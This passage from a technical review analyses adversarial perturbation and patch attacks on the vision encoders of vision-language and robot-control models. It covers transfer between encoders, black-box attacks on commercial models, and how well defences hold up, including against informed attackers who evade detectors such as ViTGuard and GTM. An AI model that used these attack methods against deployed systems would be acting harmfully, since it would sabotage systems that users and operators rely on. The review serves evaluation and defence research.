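These differences also affect the average score reduction rate in *PA-Attack*, which combines captioning, question answering and POPE. An attack raises this average more by removing the visual information behind a caption than by removing the information behind a yes-or-no answer. The ranking of attacks can therefore depend on how many benchmarks of each type the average includes.

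The no-image score is a reference point, but attacks can push accuracy below it. VT-Attack reduced the same model's VQAv2 accuracy to 21.4%, and the white-box ensemble reduced TextVQA accuracy to zero. Label-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT also pushed accuracy below chance. An attacked image can lead the model to a confident wrong answer when it might have made a good guess without an image. Testing the model on an unrelated photograph as well as noise would help separate these effects, because the score on the photograph would measure performance when the model sees a clear but wrong scene.

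## Attacking one encoder to damage models built on another

VEAttack and PA-Attack get their strongest results when they attack the encoder that the victim uses. Attackers often know less about the victim, which may combine a familiar encoder with an unknown language model, contain a fine-tuned copy of the encoder, or use a different encoder. The attack then depends on transfer, which ranges from nearly complete to almost none.

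### Why perturbations transfer

A small perturbation δ changes an encoder's features by approximately Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The attacker chooses δ to make this change large on the surrogate encoder. The attack transfers if the same δ also causes a large change in the features of the victim's encoder, which has a different J.

Suppose that one unit of change along one direction in pixel space moves encoder A's features by 3 units and doesn't affect any other encoder, while one unit along a second direction moves every encoder's features by 1 unit. The best attack on A uses the first direction and does not transfer. If further training removes a copy of A's response to that direction, an attack on the copy has to use the second direction, which moves the features of the copy, the original A and every other encoder by 1 unit each. Shared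 features therefore help attacks transfer, while specialised features can lead the attacker to directions that work on only one model.

To measure how much two robot-control models share, *When Robots Obey the Patch* fitted a linear map M from the surrogate's visual features to the victim's. The map explained about 65% of the variance, and the strongest correlations between combinations of the two sets of features were close to 1. If the part that M leaves unexplained changes by at most r during the attack, then

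‖Δz_victim‖ ≥ σ_min(M) · ‖Δz_surrogate‖ − r

With a surrogate shift of 10, σ_min = 0.5 and r = 2, the victim's features must move by at least 3. With σ_min = 0.1, the bound is −1, which guarantees no movement. The measurements suggest that the bound may well be this weak. If the models share only some directions, M may shrink the others almost to zero, which makes σ_min very small. The fit also gives little information about r, because two models can agree on ordinary images but respond differently to an attack.

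### The same encoder in different systems

VEAttack's objective doesn't involve the language model, so the same perturbation can be used against any system with the same encoder and preprocessing. In Mei and colleagues' main tests at 4/255, COCO captioning scores fell by 94% to 95% on all three models, even though OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have different language models and connectors.

TAPDreamer provides similar evidence for robots. Besides the LIBERO patch described earlier, Lu and colleagues optimised one for RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks. It cut the success rate of FastWAM, the main model they attacked, from 90.86% to zero. The same patch cut the success rate of Motus, another world action model, from 86.62% to 10.60%. With random patches of the same size, the two models' success rates were 79.20% and 82.40%, respectively.

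They also tested the patch on a real robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, with 50 trials per model and condition. The patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 92% to zero and, without further optimisation, DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. A version of DreamWAM that chooses its actions without reading the future frames it can generate also failed in simulation, so the damage does not depend on corrupting those frames. These patches are visible, so they provide little evidence about transfer under a small pixel budget.

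### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning does not always protect an encoder. Ganeshan and colleagues' attack on a public classifier still ruined Show-and-Tell's captions after two million steps of fine-tuning. However, perturbations made on related encoders did not transfer to the final AudioCLIP model.

The victim's training data seem to affect how well an attack transfers. *When Robots Obey the Patch* used OpenVLA-7B as the surrogate and attacked five models fine-tuned from it with a newer recipe. One victim, OpenVLA-oft-w, had learned all four LIBERO task suites, and the other four had learned one suite each. The attacker had full access to the surrogate but none to the victims. The table gives average success rates in per cent and, for comparison, the lowest rate achieved by any of six earlier attack objectives.

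| Surrogate's training | Victim | No patch | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long (simulated) | All four suites | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 |
| LIBERO-Long (simulated) | One suite each | 97.00 | 60.75 | 43.50 |
| Real robot recordings | All four suites | 98.25 | 65.00 | 40.25 |
| Real robot recordings | One suite each | 97.00 | 84.50 | 61.50 |

The paper calls the setting with real recordings "physical", but these success rates come from the LIBERO simulator.

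The patch transferred better when the surrogate's training resembled the victim's. With the surrogate trained on LIBERO-Long, the success rate of the victim trained only on that suite fell from 94% to 3%, while the other three single-suite victims fell only to between 43% and 66%. Four of the six earlier objectives also reduced the LIBERO-Long victim's success rate to 3% or 4% with this surrogate. With the surrogate trained on real recordings, the earlier objectives left that rate at 80% or more, so the large drops did not occur simply because this victim was easy to attack.

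The table has no results for random patches. In TAPDreamer's tests on other models, random patches lowered average success by 4 to 16 points, so some of the smaller drops here may come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

### VEAttack's transfer matrix

Mei and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP with TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images. They used each encoder to make perturbations, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, and tested them on models containing each of the three. The table shows COCO captioning scores (CIDEr), and the columns give the victim model and its encoder.

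| Encoder attacked | LLaVA, CLIP | LLaVA, TeCoA | LLaVA, FARE | OpenFlamingo, CLIP | OpenFlamingo, TeCoA | OpenFlamingo, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 3.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 26.3 | 42.7 | 36.4 |

Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected the models with robust encoders. Those made on FARE reduced the score of ordinary LLaVA from 115.5 to 38.7. The average drop across LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP was 66.7%, although Mei and colleagues report 58.5% in their text.

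Three of the attacked scores are about 4 points higher than the clean ones, probably because of the sampling difference mentioned earlier, so small differences in the table mean little.

For victims with entirely different encoders, Mei and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255.

| Encoder attacked | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
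| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations made on FARE cut MiniGPT-4's score by 91%, compared with 43% for those made on ordinary CLIP. FARE's perturbations cut the other two models' scores by 33% and 27%, while CLIP's cut them by 5% to 6%.

### Why robust encoders make better surrogates

FARE was trained to resist small perturbations, so it is unsurprising that perturbations crafted on CLIP fail against it. The success of perturbations crafted on FARE against other encoders needs more explanation.

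Mei and colleagues argue that an attack on an ordinary encoder can use superficial changes to exploit fragile features specific to that encoder. These changes don't work on a robust encoder, so the attacker has to disturb features that many models rely on. In their view, a more robust encoder therefore protects its own system but gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking others.

The results on MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL are the best evidence for this account. They compare different surrogates on the same victim, so differences between the victims' defences cannot explain them. They also fit the example with private and shared directions, in which attacking the hardened copy damages the original encoder less than attacking the original directly, but damages unrelated encoders more.

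Mei and colleagues found the same pattern in image–text retrieval. Replacing CLIP with FARE as the surrogate raised the attack's success rate on ALBEF, another vision-language model, from 16.6% to 35.4% when searching for text and from 32.2% to 48.8% when searching for images. Memory use also rose, from 6.75 to 10.52 gigabytes, which suggests that the robust encoder was larger. Its size may account for part of the gain.

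In Mei and colleagues' heat maps of changes in patch tokens, CLIP's tokens changed most when the attack targeted FARE, even more than when it targeted CLIP directly. Yet the direct attack produced worse captions, with a score of 3.7 compared with 38.7 for the attack on FARE, so the maps do not explain the scores on their own.

Another result does not fit the account. TeCoA's perturbations reduced the score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, while those made on FARE itself reduced it only to 48.6. The ordering was the same for OpenFlamingo. An attacker with the victim's exact encoder did worse than one with a related encoder. Either PGD failed to find the best perturbation on FARE, or lowering the similarity of FARE's tokens is a poor way to damage captions. Measuring how far both sets of images moved FARE's tokens would help distinguish the two.

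One could also test this account by fine-tuning a copy of CLIP for equally long on the same images without attacking them. If perturbations made on this copy transferred as poorly as those made on the original CLIP, robustness would be the likely cause, rather than fine-tuning in general. Mei and colleagues also attribute FARE's robustness to its resistance to fine-grained noise. Removing the fine detail from both sets of perturbations, rescaling them to the same budget and testing them again would show whether that detail is what fails to transfer.

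*When Robots Obey the Patch* cites earlier findings that robust image classifiers make better surrogates, but training a robust robot-control model would be too expensive. Its attack imitates one by adding a small perturbation to each image to counteract the patch, then optimising the patch against the altered image. Leaving out this step changed the victim models' average success rate only from 61.50% to 62.25%. With 400 trials, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the step had no clear effect, but it is also much weaker than adversarial training.

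### Specialised encoders as surrogates

Mei and colleagues also made perturbations using the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. The budget was again 16/255, and the table gives COCO captioning scores for 1,000 images. The clean scores come from the earlier experiments, which used a different set of images.

| Encoder attacked | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenFlamingo-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
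| None | 132.3 | 138.5 | 115.5 | 79.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 9.1 | 131.8 | 114.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 128.3 | 19.3 | 119.4 | 86.0 |

Both attacks severely damaged the model whose encoder they targeted and had almost no effect on the others. VT-Attack produced the same pattern, so the failure to transfer is not specific to VEAttack's loss.

Mei and colleagues suggest that large encoders develop features specialised to their own system and training data, and that smaller models may lack the capacity to respond to the resulting perturbations. But perturbations made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected mPLUG-Owl2 or Qwen-VL either, so the victim model's lack of capacity is at best a partial explanation. Transfer failed both ways, as one would expect if the encoders share few sensitive directions.

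To support their explanation, Mei and colleagues plotted 100 patch tokens from each of three encoders in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. Tokens from different encoders formed separate clusters. This does not show that the encoders' features carry different information, because each encoder has its own coordinate system. If one encoder's features were an exact rotation of another's, the two could still form separate clusters, even though every perturbation would lower the cosine similarity by the same amount on both. A fitted linear map, like the one used for the robot models, would account for such a rotation.

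### Whether attacking the encoder is enough

As described earlier, Mei and colleagues found that adding the language model to VEAttack's objective improved the attack only slightly and made it take almost four times as long. But they used the victim's own encoder and language model in that test, so the result does not show what helps against an unknown system.

*On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., USENIX Security 2026) argues that attacking the encoder alone understates how vulnerable these models are. Its black-box attack, MABA, also tries to disrupt the alignment between images and text, which the projector handles in the victim model. The attacker has no access to the victim and uses a public CLIP ViT-L/14 and a correct caption for each image.

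One part of MABA multiplies CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption by a learned matrix, then lowers the cosine similarity between the results. The matrix reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to 676. Li and colleagues trained it to preserve as much as possible of the information that matching images and captions share, and they treat it as a stand-in for the victim's projector.

The other part acts on the tokens in layers 12 to 17. It subtracts the average token from each token, leaving the differences that distinguish one part of the image from another. Singular value decomposition then splits these differences into patterns ordered by strength, and the attack weakens the ten strongest. FDAP, described earlier, also shrinks differences from the average token, but does not specifically target the strongest patterns.

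Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with a budget of 16/255 and 30 steps, and chose victim models whose encoders differed from the surrogate's. GPT-4o rated how well each generated caption matched the reference captions, and the scores are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. FOA-Attack is an earlier black-box attack that uses three CLIP encoders.

| Victim | Caption rating, clean | FOA-Attack | MABA | VQAv2 accuracy, clean (%) | MABA (%) |
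|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 16.4 | 48.0 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 47.2 | 26.9 | 81.0 | 52.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 43.0 | 27.2 | 79.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | Not reported | 42.1 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | Not reported | 44.0 | 72.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | Not reported | 39.1 | 79.7 | 57.9 |

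MABA shows that ordinary CLIP can be a much better surrogate than VEAttack's transfer results suggest. On MiniGPT-4, MABA reduced the CIDEr score by 66%, compared with 43% for VEAttack's perturbations made on CLIP at the same budget. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images and possibly different versions of the victim. MABA had little effect on a LLaVA model with a robust CLIP encoder, lowering its caption rating from 68.5 to 62.6.

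The evidence that earlier attacks fell short because they left out the projector is much weaker. MABA's stand-in for the projector acts on embeddings of the whole image, whereas a typical projector receives patch tokens. Li and colleagues trained the stand-in with correct captions on the same COCO test split that supplied the attacked images, which may have favoured the attack. Their sensitivity tests vary only the part of the attack that weakens token patterns, so they do not show how much the stand-in contributed.

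The earlier attacks in the comparison also had a harder goal, because they pushed each image towards a chosen target, while MABA only had to move it away from its original meaning. The comparison did not include VEAttack, which has the same kind of goal as MABA. MABA needs only CLIP's two public encoders, so its success is better evidence for improving the attack's objective than for attacking more of the system.

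An ablation in *When Robots Obey the Patch* also suggests that the attack depends mainly on visual features. Under the full attack, the victim models had a success rate of 61.50%. Removing the objective on the encoder's and projector's features raised it to 85.75%. Removing the loss that draws attention from the instruction's words to the patch raised it only to 62.50%, and removing the loss that compares the patch with words raised it to 63.50%, both within sampling error. Within the feature objective, the term based on cosine similarity mattered more than the one based on distance, much as in VEAttack.

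Li and colleagues found that a larger language model gave little protection. Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters received similar caption ratings under attack. InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter encoder resisted the attack better than those with a 300-million-parameter encoder, but they also had larger language models. Fine-tuning BLIP-2's encoder on COCO captions also made it more resistant, but the test images came from COCO, so the improvement may reflect training on similar data more than a general defence.

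On the three commercial models, MABA roughly halved the caption ratings and lowered question-answering accuracy by 11 to 22 points. These figures may not apply to the newer models the developers have since released. Li and colleagues report no results for other attacks or random noise on these three models, so it is unclear how much of the damage any perturbation of 16/255 would have caused.

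## Defences and how well they have been tested

A deployer can defend a system by training the encoder so that its tokens change less under attack, cleaning the image before encoding, or looking for suspicious tokens while the model runs. For each defence, it matters whether the test included an informed attacker, who knows about the defence and optimises the image with it in place, because a defence that stops every existing attack may still fail against such an attacker.

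### Training the encoder

TeCoA and FARE, the robust encoders in Mei and colleagues' transfer tests, are copies of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on attacked images. Training alternates between finding a perturbation that raises the loss and adjusting the encoder's weights to lower it on the attacked image. The two methods differ mainly in the loss they use.

TeCoA trains against mismatches between images and class names. As *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains, it pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the text embedding of the correct class and pushes it away from those of the other classes. A standard loss of this kind is

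L = −log [exp(s(f(x̃), t_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(f(x̃), tₖ)/τ)]

Here f(x̃) is the embedding of the attacked image, tₖ is the text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", y is the correct class and s is cosine similarity. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates the classes. The loss is low for an attacked photograph of a brown dog on a sofa if the image's embedding stays much closer to "dog" than to any other class name, even if the embedding no longer captures the colour or the sofa.

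*Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which uses no text and trains against feature drift:

minimise over θ: max over δ of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

The original encoder f₀ stays fixed while the copy f_θ is trained to give each attacked image the embedding that f₀ gives the clean version. Because the perturbation δ may be zero, the loss also limits how much the embeddings of clean images change. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes this method as a way to reduce TeCoA's overfitting.

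The drops in performance on clean images fit this difference. In the clean scores that Mei and colleagues report, switching from ordinary CLIP to TeCoA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captioning score by 24%, while switching to FARE lowered it by 11%. OpenFlamingo's score fell by 16% with TeCoA and 7% with FARE.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes such losses to brief fine-tuning on ImageNet and proposes training CLIP on attacked images from the start of pretraining. Other methods trade clean accuracy for robustness. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 23.84% higher accuracy than FARE on attacked images, but 3.41% lower accuracy on clean images.

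Newer methods still leave a large gap between clean and attacked accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images and their captions. In a preliminary test on ViT-B/16, average accuracy over 14 classification datasets was 56.1% on clean images and 33.6% under the stronger of two attacks, with a budget of only 1/255.

### FARE's loss and the patch tokens

According to Mei and colleagues, the attack in FARE's training maximises the change in the class token. TeCoA's loss also depends on the class token, from which CLIP computes its image embedding. Neither loss directly penalises changes to the patch tokens, which most vision-language models take as input.

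Suppose the class token attends equally to two patches, and an attack adds 3 to one entry of the first patch's value vector and subtracts 3 from the same entry of the second's. The changes cancel in the class token's update, so the loss would stay the same, but a language model would receive two altered patch tokens. The training attack may also be too weak, because attacking the class token of ordinary CLIP changed the patch tokens less than attacking them directly did.

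TeCoA and FARE train only on the class token, but they also give the patch tokens considerable protection. In Mei and colleagues' tests at 8/255, with the attack computed on the victim's own encoder, VEAttack cut LLaVA's captioning score by 97% with ordinary CLIP, 71% with TeCoA and 53% with FARE. Repeating the test with the patch tokens added to FARE's loss would show how much of the remaining damage comes from leaving them out.

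The supplement to *PA-Attack* tests two attacks on models with these encoders:

| Benchmark | Victim's encoder | VEAttack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | TeCoA | 43.9 | 25.8 |
| COCO | FARE | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Flickr30k | TeCoA | 24.2 | 15.1 |
| Flickr30k | FARE | 34.1 | 30.7 |
| TextVQA | TeCoA | 16.5 | 10.6 |
| TextVQA | FARE | 22.2 | 14.1 |

The table doesn't give the metric, pixel budget or clean scores. The numbers are probably scores after the attack, since PA-Attack did more damage according to the text. The attacker presumably had the robust encoders' gradients, because perturbations made on ordinary CLIP hardly affect these encoders.

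If the victim was LLaVA-1.5-7B, as in several of the supplement's other tests, Mei and colleagues' clean scores imply that PA-Attack reduced the COCO score by about 71% with TeCoA and 54% with FARE. PA-Attack's reduction on ordinary CLIP was about 96%. VEAttack reduced the score by about 50% with either defence. *PA-Attack* presents its attack as harder to defend against. The TeCoA and TextVQA results fit that claim, but on captions FARE weakened both attacks almost equally.

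A deployer can harden the encoder once and use it for many tasks. For example, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) replaces LLaVA's encoder with a fine-tuned copy, then tests classification, captioning and question answering.

### Cleaning the image

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder. DiffPure, a well-known method, adds noise to the image and then reconstructs a clean version with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. The added noise masks the perturbation, but it also destroys fine detail that the model can only approximate.

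*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffPure against prompt injection, in which an altered image makes a vision-language model follow the attacker's instructions or output a chosen text. One family of these attacks had average success rates of 91% to 99.6% across three undefended models, and DiffPure reduced the rate to zero on all three. DiffPure also stopped every attack in a second family, including some with no limit on pixel changes.

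DiffPure raised the time per answer from 3.28 to 7.22 seconds and seriously damaged text in images. When asked for the total price of two bottles of wine, the model correctly answered $249.98 without DiffPure, but it answered $233.98 after DiffPure had purified the image.

These success rates do not show that purification would stop VEAttack. A prompt injection fails if the model does not produce the attacker's text, even if its answer about the image is poor. VEAttack succeeds whenever the answer is wrong, so a defence against it has to restore the correct description. The attackers also did not account for DiffPure when they made their images.

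Cleaning an image with JPEG compression takes less computation. JPEG describes each small block as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding step is 10, a perturbation that moves a strength from 11 to 14 disappears, because both values become 10. But one that moves it from 14 to 16 grows, because 14 becomes 10 and 16 becomes 20. An attacker who knows about this defence can look for changes that rounding enlarges.

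In the experiments on ImageBind and AudioCLIP described earlier, JPEG compression stopped most attacks that did not account for it, but attacks that approximated JPEG during optimisation still usually succeeded. Those attacks targeted whole-image embeddings, so it is uncertain how compression would affect patch-token attacks at 4/255.

### Detecting changes across the whole image

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) is a detector for ViT classifiers. It hides a random half of the image's patches and reconstructs them from the rest using a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images to fill in missing patches. The classifier then processes both the original image and the reconstruction.

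One version of the detector compares the class token's attention rollout for the original image and its reconstruction, and the other compares the class token's vector. The system rejects the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. Reconstruction is meant to change a clean image very little but remove part of an attack.

Sun and colleagues tested seven attacks on the whole image and two with adversarial patches, using ViT-B classifiers on three datasets of small images. The attacks that capped the change to each pixel used limits of about 8/255 or 15/255. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For white-box PGD, both versions of the detector had an AUC of at least 0.979 on every dataset and model.

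Other attacks were harder to detect. On Tiny-ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, the class-token version scored only 0.755 against perturbations made on a ResNet surrogate. Against Patch-Fool on the same dataset with 16-pixel patches, the class-token version scored 0.780 and the attention version 0.994. Attention can be a useful signal, but some successful attacks barely change it in the layer being checked.

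The results for adversarial patches also depended on reconstructing the whole image in two passes, which a deployer might not know to do. With one pass, the random mask might leave an adversarial patch untouched. For the other attacks, Sun and colleagues reconstructed only half of the image.

The informed attacker in the ViTGuard tests knew the classifier, the autoencoder and both distances, and included the distances in the attack's loss. With the detector set to reject 1% of clean images, the share of successful attacks fell from 55.8% to 24.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 42.4% to 11.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. About 44% and 27% of the images that fooled the classifier therefore escaped detection. Setting the detector to reject 5% of clean images cut the success rates to 6.7% and 5.6%. The detector made the attack harder, but the claim that informed attacks "fail to compromise ViTGuard" is too strong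 for the 1% setting.

All these attacks were designed to change a classifier's label. The experiments did not include VEAttack, which might be easy to detect because it changes the features so much. For a vision-language model, comparing the patch tokens of the two images would be a more direct test than comparing their class tokens.

### Suppressing influential tokens

Zhang and colleagues developed gradient token masking (GTM) for vision-language models after finding that prompt injections often depend on a few visual tokens. They found this by replacing short runs of tokens with zeros, one run at a time. Most replacements made no difference, but a few stopped the attack.

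To find the important tokens, GTM uses the vector h₁ from which the language model predicts the first word of its answer. The score for visual token j is

sⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ ‖h₁‖‖

where ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to that token. The score measures how strongly the length of h₁ responds to a small change in the token. GTM sets the 5% of tokens with the highest scores to zero, about 29 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, and then generates the answer.

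Zhang and colleagues also give a proof that these scores rank the tokens in roughly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full loss. The proof is less informative than the experiments because it assumes that the gradient for the rest of the answer points in nearly the same direction as h₁, which is much of what needs proving.

The tests of GTM covered prompt injections and jailbreaks (attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests) on Qwen2-VL-7B, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The allowed change to each pixel ranged from 16 colour levels to unlimited, and some attacks used visible patches. GTM reduced the average success rate of one family of prompt injections to between 0% and 1.6%. Some attacks that altered both the image and the text still succeeded about 20% to 25% of the time.

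GTM added only 0.22 seconds per answer. The main text reports virtually no loss of ability, but an appendix shows Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, falling from 62.3 to 56.8. Its accuracy on a test of tiny objects in large images fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. These losses are unsurprising, because a token's high score shows that it is influential, not that it is corrupted.

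Informed attackers did much better than uninformed ones. The table shows jailbreak success rates in per cent. The uninformed results come from the main experiments and the informed results from the appendix.

| Budget (colour levels) | No defence | GTM, uninformed attacker | GTM, penalty on high scores | GTM, masking during optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 19.1 |
| 64 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 31.8 |

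The strongest informed attack applied GTM's masking at every step, so it had to work through the remaining tokens. A third attack, which used a smooth approximation of the masking, never produced a successful image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation, so the third attack's failure is weak evidence that GTM is robust.

GTM seems poorly suited to representation attacks. VEAttack and PA-Attack can damage tokens across the whole grid, and removing 29 of them would leave the other 547 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested neither attack, and their whole-image perturbation budgets were all at least four times the usual 4/255.

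### Defences against visible patches

The two defences in this group rely on the attack being confined to a small region.

STRAP-ViT, from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, examines the tokens just after the network has converted the patches into vectors. It turns each token into a probability distribution p with a softmax and compares it with q, the average distribution for that position in clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

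JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The defence selects the most unusual tokens, usually two to eight, and applies a random combination of three operations: capping each token vector's length, shrinking it towards a fixed point, and passing it through a softmax.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 classifiers on ImageNet and Caltech-101, with square adversarial patches 25 to 50 pixels wide. In one test on ImageNet, a 40-pixel patch reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the STRAP-ViT defence restored it to 78.8%. On clean images, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

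Reporting errors weaken this evidence. One table contains an impossible top-5 accuracy of 100.3%. The two-, three- and four-patch results for one attack are identical to the single-patch results for another, so the multi-patch results are unreliable.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also say that the altered tokens should cover at least half of the adversarial patch. Two 16-pixel tokens cover at most 32% of a 40-pixel square, so the defence would need at least four.

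The evaluation did include an informed attacker, who kept the patch's divergence within the range of clean tokens and trained the patch to survive the random operations. This attacker lowered accuracy by at most 15% relative to the clean baseline. The brief account omits the number of steps and restarts the attack used, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

STRAP-ViT is unlikely to detect VEAttack because the defence examines tokens before the first attention layer. At that point, a pixel change of 4/255 has changed each token only slightly, and the large changes develop in later layers. Even if STRAP-ViT detected a change, it would alter only a few tokens.

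*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) replaces each pixel with a kind of weighted median of its neighbours, in windows three, five and seven pixels wide. It gives more weight to neighbours that are close, similar in colour or in a region with high attention. A ViT then classifies many partial views of the filtered image and combines the results, so a small adversarial patch affects only some of them.

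Khanal and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with one to four adversarial patches in the corners of the image. With one patch covering 1% of the image, robust accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 43.8% for Smoothed-ViT, an earlier defence that also combines partial views. With four such patches, the figures were 46.3% and 31.2%.

Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rose from one to four. Clean accuracy is measured on images without patches, so the number of patches should not affect it unless the system's settings also changed.

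They report no test against an attacker who knows about the filter. A patch covering 1% of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide. Near its centre, even a seven-pixel window contains only pixels from the patch, so the filter can smooth the pattern but cannot recover the image beneath. Such an attacker could optimise a coarser pattern that survives smoothing.

Khanal and colleagues also show that the filter reduces errors caused by a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, but this does not test it against an attacker trying to evade it. They describe their method as limited to patch-based corruption. The filter might also weaken small changes across the whole image, as JPEG compression can, but they did not test this.

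### Withholding features, maps or the encoder's identity

If a system contains an unmodified public encoder, withholding its features or attention maps has little effect on an attacker who knows which encoder it is. The attacker can compute both offline, with exact gradients and no queries, so query limits do not help either. An attacker without attention maps could still use VEAttack, or could run PA-Attack without its attention weights, since the weights added little in the 100-step tests.

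Hiding the encoder's name adds a step to the attack, but the method described earlier can often identify the encoder if it is among the attacker's candidates.

Withholding features and attribution maps is more effective when the encoder is private. Without the features, the attacker cannot estimate gradients from them and has to work from text answers or a surrogate model. Withholding attribution maps also removes the feedback that some query attacks need to falsify them, but users can then no longer use the maps to check answers.

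Attacks made on a surrogate model can still be effective. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 classifier's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 85.0% to 34.2% under perturbations made on a ResNet, and to 22.7% under the stronger of two attacks made on a small DeiT. White-box PGD reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbation budget was about 15/255. Transfer between the encoders of vision-language models is often much weaker.

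A deployer could combine secrecy with training by fine-tuning a copy of the encoder for robustness and keeping it private. In Mei and colleagues' transfer tests, perturbations made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected LLaVA with FARE, but those made on TeCoA badly damaged its captions. Such a copy may therefore stop an attacker who has only ordinary CLIP but fail against one who also has another robust encoder.
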